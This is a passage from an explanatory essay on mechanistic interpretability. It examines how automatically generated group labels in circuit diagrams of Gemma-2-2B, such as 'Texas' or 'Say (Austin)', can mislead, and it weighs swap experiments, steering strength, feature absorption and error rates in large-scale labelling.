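However, the correction not only removed the information in the labels from the unlabelled sets but also cut their attempts from seven to one, and they could no longer avoid harmful features by luck. Dividing the top 200 features into random subsets and giving them seven attempts would show how much of the fall comes from losing the labels. One passage in the paper also seems to predate the correction. It describes 22 states as easy for every method except shuffled labels, which is impossible if the top 200 features worked for only one state.

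### From a changed answer to a mechanism

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a philosophical definition of representation whose two conditions come from Freiesleben (2026). A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears and changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. Probe prompts test the first condition, and swaps test the second.

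A successful swap is good evidence that the amplified features together carry information about a particular answer, because nothing in the Fort Wayne prompt favours Saint Paul over the other capitals and random features rarely produce the target. As with the hand-made supernodes, this evidence applies only to the set as a whole, and one version of the Indiana–Minnesota swap amplified 82 features.

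A successful intervention doesn't show that the features form the circuit in the diagram. If researchers amplify a "Say (Saint Paul)" group and the model outputs "Saint Paul", this confirms that the group promotes that answer, but the intervention bypasses the step from the state to its capital. Swapping only the intermediate field tests that step better, because the model still has to compute the capital from the state. These swaps succeeded for 24.1 percent of US pairs and 63.3 percent of book pairs. These results are stronger evidence of two-step reasoning than the higher success rates from swaps that include the answer field, although the automatic groups for a state may still contain some features that promote its capital directly.

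A replacement model can also reach the right answer while containing indirect effects that don't exist in the original model, which Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Their intervention method guarantees that some direct effects on earlier features agree with the graph. They therefore regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence, although the output alone can't show which mechanism produced it.

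The logits suggest that many hits are not simple replacements. With the best subset for each US pair, the target's logit rose and the original answer's fell at the first token in 34.9 percent of cases, and 80 percent of these were hits. These hits account for only about 28 percentage points of the total hit rate of around 70 percent. In many of the other hits, both logits probably fell, but the original answer's fell further. This means the swap changed much more than the choice between two capitals, though that isn't a failure in itself, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits.

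If a swap works only when a feature is several times more active than it ever is on a real Minnesota prompt, the swap shows what the feature can do but not what it normally does. Ronge and colleagues found that steering features in Meta's Llama 3.1 worked in some cases but was sensitive to the layer, strength and context. They warn that researchers use steering both to control models and to confirm that they have interpreted a feature correctly. Trying several strengths until one works weakens that confirmation, unless researchers try the same strengths on the controls.

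*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes two checks that would help. The first inserts the activation the model produces on the correct prompt, to test whether that activation is sufficient at the chosen point. The second reduces the steering to the size of the change that would occur naturally. For Minnesota, this would mean giving the state features the activations they have on a prompt about a Minnesota city, without amplifying them further.

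Birardi and Paulo don't claim to have fully identified the mechanism. They also didn't run the same swaps on groups made by clustering or by a language model, so their results don't show that probe prompting makes better groups than those methods. The same swaps could test those groups too. A more demanding test would swap only the state features, at their natural strength, and record whether the "Say (Saint Paul)" features become active before the answer appears. If they did, the result would support the connection between the two groups as well as their labels. If the answer changed while those features stayed inactive, the change would have come through a route that the diagram leaves out.

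## How can a group's label mislead?

Most readers of a finished circuit diagram see the names of the groups but never the measurements behind them. A short name like "Texas" can stand for several different claims about the features, and good evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

### Four meanings of one label

One feature in Patel and colleagues' Dallas graph is active on the names of US states. It promotes "governor" and suppresses words related to the federal government. GPT-5 mini labeled it "say governor", but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might have called it "US states". Both labels are accurate, but neither explains how the feature contributes to the answer "Austin", since the sentence isn't about a governor.

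A reader could take the label "Texas" to mean any of four things:

| What the reader concludes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The features are active on texts about Texas. | Activations on texts about Texas and on comparison texts about other things |
| The features represent Texas. | Activity on texts that refer to Texas in other words, little activity on near neighbours such as Oklahoma, and a change in how the model treats Texas when a researcher changes the features |
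| The features promote "Texas". | A list of the output tokens whose logits the features raise |
| The model uses Texas to reach this answer. | Interventions on this prompt, at strengths that occur naturally, that change the later features as well as the answer, with the same interventions on other features as a control |

Automatic grouping provides only part of this evidence. Probe prompting records where features are active, but its "Say" names describe what features promote, which is why the role of feature 74108 remained unclear. ADAG calculates promotion directly, but showing that the model relies on a concept still requires an intervention. Even then, a label can be good enough to select useful features and still describe them wrongly. The swaps with shuffled Dallas labels failed, which shows at most that the original labels were useful for selecting features.

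Evidence that a group promotes an answer also needs a control in every domain. Birardi and Paulo once used target recovery as a main test of their labels, checking whether the logit of the desired answer rises above its normal value at some point in the output. In US swaps that initially lowered the logits of both answers, the target recovered in 92 percent of cases with the labelled groups and 29 percent with random features. In the same test on books, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. They suggest that with so few possible authors, almost any large disturbance can raise the target author's logit, and they now treat recovery only as supporting evidence.

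### Labels that cover too much or too little

When Birardi and Paulo swapped Vermont for Kansas, the model wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson". Hutchinson is a city in Kansas, but Topeka is the capital. Changing the strength of the intervention didn't help, and they concluded that the features in the "Kansas" group seem to encode Kansas cities rather than Topeka specifically.

The label "Kansas" is roughly right, since the features clearly have something to do with the state. But it would be a mistake to expect them to lead to whatever the model knows about Kansas, including its capital.

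The intervention may also have caused the error. When the target was Oklahoma, the model named Tulsa at strength 20 but Oklahoma City at strength 5, so too strong an intervention can produce the right state but the wrong city. No strength corrected the Kansas swap, which favours Birardi and Paulo's explanation. However, they also use a swap from Vermont to Kansas as their example of a different problem, in which the target's advantage collapses at lower strengths, and one pair of states can't cleanly illustrate both problems.

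A researcher could learn more by using the group on a question whose answer isn't a city, such as "The state directly south of the state containing Burlington is". If the features represent Kansas, the answer should change from "Massachusetts" to "Oklahoma". If they promote Kansas cities, a city should appear in this answer too. The test only works if Gemma-2-2B can normally answer the same question about Kansas.

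A swap can fail for reasons other than a bad label. In the small sample used to study how strongly swaps disturb the model, 12 swaps missed despite a moderate disturbance. Birardi and Paulo attribute three of these to unspecific features and another three to their own scoring, which rejected correct answers such as "St. Paul" for "Saint Paul". The other six were near misses or cases where the signal collapsed.

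Comparing circuits is an easier way to find labels that are too narrow. Of the features that changed groups between the Dallas and Oakland circuits, four went from "Texas" to "California" and three from "Dallas" to "Oakland". These labels are probably too narrow, as with the features that went from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Someone who saw only the Dallas diagram would have no reason to suspect this, but a near-miss probe about Oklahoma would reveal it without a second circuit.

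A label can also assign a feature to the wrong step of the circuit. In a swap from Windows to Oculus, where the answer is the company's founder, the features labelled as the company seem to have encoded the product instead. This is easy to miss because Oculus is the name of both a headset and the company that developed it. Product features could make the model write about headsets without making it more likely to name the founder, Palmer Luckey.

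For Windows, the product and the company are easier to separate. A feature that represents Microsoft should also be active on texts about Excel and Xbox, but a Windows feature should not. For Oculus, a researcher could compare texts about wearing the headset with texts about the company's staff or its sale to Facebook.

### Accidents of spelling

Suppose a circuit about Huckleberry Finn contains a feature named "Finn". It may represent Mark Twain's character, but "Finn" also means a person from Finland and is the beginning of "Finnish". A feature that only detects these letters would peak in the same place. Two more texts would help tell a character feature from a letter feature. "Huck and Jim drifted down the river on their raft" refers to the character without his surname, and "The Finn flew home to Helsinki" uses the word for someone else.

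Cutting names to their first word can also make a label ambiguous. The capital of Oklahoma is Oklahoma City, so a group called "Say (Oklahoma)" could promote either the state or its capital, which belong to different steps of the circuit. Birardi suggests matching the longest known name instead of keeping the first token. This would be a clear improvement, but the software would still have to determine which of the two the features promote.

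Spelling can also mislead a program that searches the finished labels. When Patel and colleagues searched for intermediate places, their software treated "University" as a match for "University of Budapest" and missed the connection between "Portuguese" and "Portugal". Correcting such errors by hand is practical for 100 graphs but not for many thousands.

The paintings domain is a harder case. Its answers are first names such as "Claude", "Pablo" and "Leonardo", which have many associations outside painting. Birardi and Paulo suggest that amplifying features that peak on "Claude" in a circuit about Monet pushes the model towards these other meanings. Swapping the painter and first-name groups failed for 89 of the 90 pairs. The one success, from *La Grande Jatte* to *Water Lilies*, was easy because "Claude" already ranked third before the intervention.

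This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A swap counts as a hit whenever the right name appears, so features that promoted "Claude" in any sense should still have succeeded. The ambiguity can explain the failures only if the features are active on the name but promote words associated with some other Claude. A label such as "Claude" would then correctly describe where the features are active but not what they promote.

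Birardi and Paulo give two further reasons for the weak results. The groups for the painter and the first name overlap, so combining them adds little. Paintings also had the highest proportion of error nodes of any domain, at 17 percent, so more of the circuit was missing from the graph. Asking for surnames instead of first names would help separate these explanations. If the hit rate rose sharply, the ambiguous first names were probably the cause, but if it stayed low, the missing parts of the circuit would be a more likely cause.

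### Concepts that no probe mentions

Probe prompting can only build names from the words in the seed prompt and the probes. None of the five Dallas probes contains the word "southern", so the software could not name a feature "southern states" even if that were the best description, and would have to use something like "Texas" instead.

The naming rules have no way to show that a feature suppresses an output, which could seriously distort a circuit. If Gemma-2-2B has a feature like ADAG's "not[southern capitals]" cluster, and it peaks just before "Austin", the rules could name it "Say (Austin)", although it makes "Austin" less likely.

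One simple check compares a feature's highest activation on the probes with its highest activation on ordinary text. If a feature reaches 100 on web pages and only 8 on the probes, the probes probably don't cover its main concept, and the software should leave it unnamed. But a strong response to a probe doesn't show that the label is right, since a feature can respond strongly to "Texas" because it represents the whole South.

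Birardi proposes using Neuronpedia's automated descriptions to clarify ambiguous group names. These descriptions draw on a much wider range of texts than the probes do, so they could supply words that the probes lack. They would be most useful if the software flagged every group whose name has little in common with its members' descriptions.

### One name for several meanings

Members of a group can also differ in what they mean outside the prompt, as with the "capital (economics)" feature in the Dallas graph. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to merge groups for irrelevant senses of a word under a name of the form "capital (general)". This sensibly separates finance features from those for capital cities. But "capital (general)" sounds like a broad concept that includes capital cities, so a reader is unlikely to guess that its members are about money.

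Another feature in the same graph responds to large cities, including New York, Mumbai, Chicago and London. On the Dallas prompt, it could reasonably belong in a group called "cities". If the software put it in a group called "Dallas" because that was the only city in the prompt, the label would hide nearly everything else the feature responds to.

An average score can hide members that don't fit the group's label. The automatic Dallas groups have 57 members on average, and if ten members of a group that size didn't fit, the label would still have an accuracy of 82 percent. Scoring each member separately and listing the worst ones next to the group's name would be more useful. A person could then decide whether each one belongs because of its role on this prompt, as the "synergy" feature did in the Michael Jordan circuit, or was included by mistake.

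### When the annotator knows the expected story

The Dallas prompt could bias GPT-5 mini toward naming a group "Texas", despite the rule that group names must come from the members' descriptions. Patel and colleagues also instruct GPT-5 mini to include in a feature's description any name that recurs in the texts that activate the feature, even if only a minority of them contain it. This adds to the risk, because with five texts per feature, two that mention Texas could be enough to put it in the description.

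The grouping step would receive the word "Texas" in the feature's description even if the other three were about Georgia, Alabama and Tennessee. The group's name could therefore follow every rule and still mislead.

The best way to check a group's label is to have a second language model name the finished group from its activating texts alone, without the prompt. The group descriptions in Patel and colleagues' evaluation can't serve as this check because they draw on feature descriptions that GPT-5 mini wrote while it could see the prompt.

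People can make the same error. A researcher who has seen the Claude 3.5 Haiku diagram expects to find "Texas" and "say a capital" in the Dallas graph, and may stop looking once a feature seems to fit.

### "AssemblyCulture" or "(Texas) related"?

Neuronpedia's automated description of feature 12928 in layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B was "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting labeled it "(Texas) related". In the text that activated the feature most, Birardi found a Texas government document containing both "Texas" and "Austin". He presents this as support for the probe prompting label.

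The document makes the label "(Texas) related" plausible, but it's only one text, and "government documents", "legal language" or "Austin" would fit it equally well. The probes don't show which label is right either, since a feature with this name can respond almost as strongly to "Dallas" and "state" as to "Texas". Birardi also examined the document with the Texas interpretation already in mind.

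The label "AssemblyCulture" may look like a mistake because it describes the tokens the feature promotes rather than the texts that activate it. AssemblyCulture is a setting in programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform, and some automated descriptions draw on both promoted tokens and activating texts. If the label came from the promoted tokens, it could correctly describe the feature's direct effect on the output and still be useless for understanding the Dallas prompt. A feature in layer 1 mostly acts through later layers, so the tokens it promotes directly may reveal little about its role.

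Both labels can therefore be right. The feature could be active on texts about Texas and slightly promote a programming term, or it could be polysemantic and respond to both Texas and the programming term. Or both labels could be wrong, with the feature responding to official documents of any kind.

Testing the feature on four short texts would narrow down what it responds to: a Texas government document, an Oklahoma government document, a recipe from Texas and a .NET settings file. If it were active only on the two Texas texts, that would support Birardi's label. If it were active on the two government documents, that would favour a label about official language. A strong response to the settings file would make "AssemblyCulture" a reasonable description of the input as well. Even if the results clearly favoured Texas, showing that the feature helps produce "Austin" would require changing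 its activation on the Dallas prompt.

On the published evidence, "(Texas) related" is the more useful starting point for studying this circuit, but it isn't yet a better general description of the feature.

### Lessons from tests of single features

Researchers found similar problems before they began labelling groups automatically. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early Google language model. The sentences that activated a neuron most could suggest one simple concept in one collection of texts and a different one in another, though a label based on either collection alone would have seemed convincing.

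In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They checked whether each neuron was active on all texts that fitted its explanation and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the explained concept. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect.

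Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) extended such tests to sparse autoencoders in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Such solutions also contain many typical words, such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that detects one of these words would look like a reasoning feature.

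For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the team selected the 100 features that best separated the two kinds of text. They then inserted a few of each feature's favourite words into texts without reasoning. They measured the effect with Cohen's d,

d = (mean activation with the words − mean activation without them) / pooled standard deviation.

If the average activation rises from 1 to 3 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect size d is 1. Ma and colleagues classified a feature as driven by words if d was at least 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Inserting a few words activated between 45 and 90 percent of the candidate features, depending on the combination.

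A language model then tried to find counterexamples for the remaining features. It wrote texts that activated the features but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated the features. No feature passed all the tests. In a small steering experiment, changing the features had little effect on benchmark scores.

These results are a strong warning, but they don't prove that the models lack reasoning features. Ma and colleagues use a deliberately strict definition, and they classify each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting words. A large d means only that a feature's activity rose above its usual level on ordinary text. That activity may still be well below the feature's level on real reasoning. A word like "wait" could also cause the model to represent a change of mind.

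The team also offers a mathematical reason why a sparse feature might follow a word instead of the wider behaviour. They write the model's activity during reasoning as

h = a · v₁ + b · g,

where v₁ is the direction for a recurring word and g is random variation over k − 1 other directions, representing the many ways to reason. A sparse code with penalty λ reduces each coordinate by λ/2 and sets the small ones to zero. The word occupies one direction, so it loses little. The rest of the activity consists of many small coordinates, and the share of its squared size that survives is on average at most

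√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

If a = b and λ = 0.4b, the word keeps 80 percent of its size. The limit for the remaining activity is 48 percent if it covers 25 directions, 5.4 percent if it covers 100 and less than 0.01 percent if it covers 400. The model is highly simplified and doesn't describe how an autoencoder learns. But transcoders also have to keep most features inactive, so similar pressure could favour a detector of the word "Texas" over a richer representation of the state.

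The same two tests would work for circuit labels. To test a group labeled "Texas", a researcher could put the word in an unrelated sentence, such as "She ordered Texas toast with her eggs", and then refer to the state without naming it, as in "the Lone Star State". If the group responds only to the sentence about toast, its label describes the word "Texas" rather than the state.

### When a feature is silent on its own concept

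Labels can also fail because another feature represents part of the concept, which researchers call feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word. The label "starts with S" seems obvious for this feature, but it misses that exception. A more specific feature for "short" is active instead, and removing it had a far larger effect than removing any other feature.

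The likely cause is again the pressure to use few features. If the feature for "short" also carries the first-letter information, the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that absorption is often partial, with the general feature staying weakly active while other features supply the rest of the information.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that absorption accounted for only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's main feature missed. In one autoencoder, absorption was spread across about 79 features per letter, 26 of which accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. In the autoencoders with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing features didn't begin with the letter in question.

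The paper therefore describes absorption as an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other. It also notes that the absorption rate depends on the label a person chose for the general feature. Not activating on "short" counts as an error only if "starts with S" was the right label for that feature.

If absorption occurs in a circuit, a missing group would be only weak evidence that the concept is missing. A "Dallas" feature might also encode that the city is in Texas, leaving a separate "Texas" feature inactive. The label "Dallas" would correctly describe when the feature is active but omit the link to Texas, the step that matters most. These studies examined sparse autoencoders, mostly with first letters, so it isn't clear how often this happens with states and transcoders. A researcher could check by removing the "Dallas" features on a prompt where no "Texas" feature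 is active and testing whether the model still identifies the state.

### Are labels only hypotheses?

Defenders of automatic labelling can reply that nobody should treat the labels as findings. Birardi calls them initial hypotheses that help researchers decide where to look, and says people still have to check the groups. Patel and colleagues also treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. On this view, a wrong label wastes only a few minutes, because the researcher will notice the problem when examining the features.

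That's a good defence when someone studies one circuit closely. If a swap fails, they can open the "Kansas" group and find out what its features promote. Finding those features without a label would have taken much longer.

The defence is weaker when software labels graphs by the thousand. Patel and colleagues reviewed ten of their 1,000 Wikipedia graphs. If each graph had about seven groups, as in their comparison with human annotations, the reviewed graphs contained about 70 of roughly 7,000 labels. Another language model still used the unreviewed 99 percent to decide which graphs people would see.

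Feature descriptions are wrong often enough to matter in a graph with hundreds of features. In a test on the 15 graphs that people had also annotated, a language model had to pick each feature's description from ten options, based on the evidence for that feature. It was right 79.9 percent of the time. At that rate, a graph with 585 features would have about 118 descriptions that fail the test. The true error rate could be lower, because some of the model's mistakes may come from features with similar descriptions.

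Selecting graphs that look unusual can concentrate labeling errors. Suppose that 20 graphs in 1,000 contain a real surprise and 100 contain a wrong label that looks like one. If the screening model can't distinguish the two, only one in six of the graphs it selects will be worth studying. Reviewers can discard the mislabeled graphs, but they won't see interesting graphs that were left out because their labels were dull. The arithmetic circuits would be easy to miss this way because their groups have names like "plus sign".

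Some proposed uses don't involve reviewing individual labels. Birardi suggests comparing many circuits to see whether output-promoting features always concentrate in layer 7 and above. But his rules never assign that role to features in lower layers, so the answer would be yes no matter how many circuits were compared.

Checking a random sample of labels would make large-scale use much safer. If a reviewer checked 100 of the 7,000 labels and found no errors, the error rate across all 7,000 would probably be below 3 percent, which still allows for up to about 210 wrong labels. At five minutes per label, the check would take about a day. The reviewer would first have to decide which meaning of a label to test, since "Kansas" could correctly describe where the features are active without explaining the answer.
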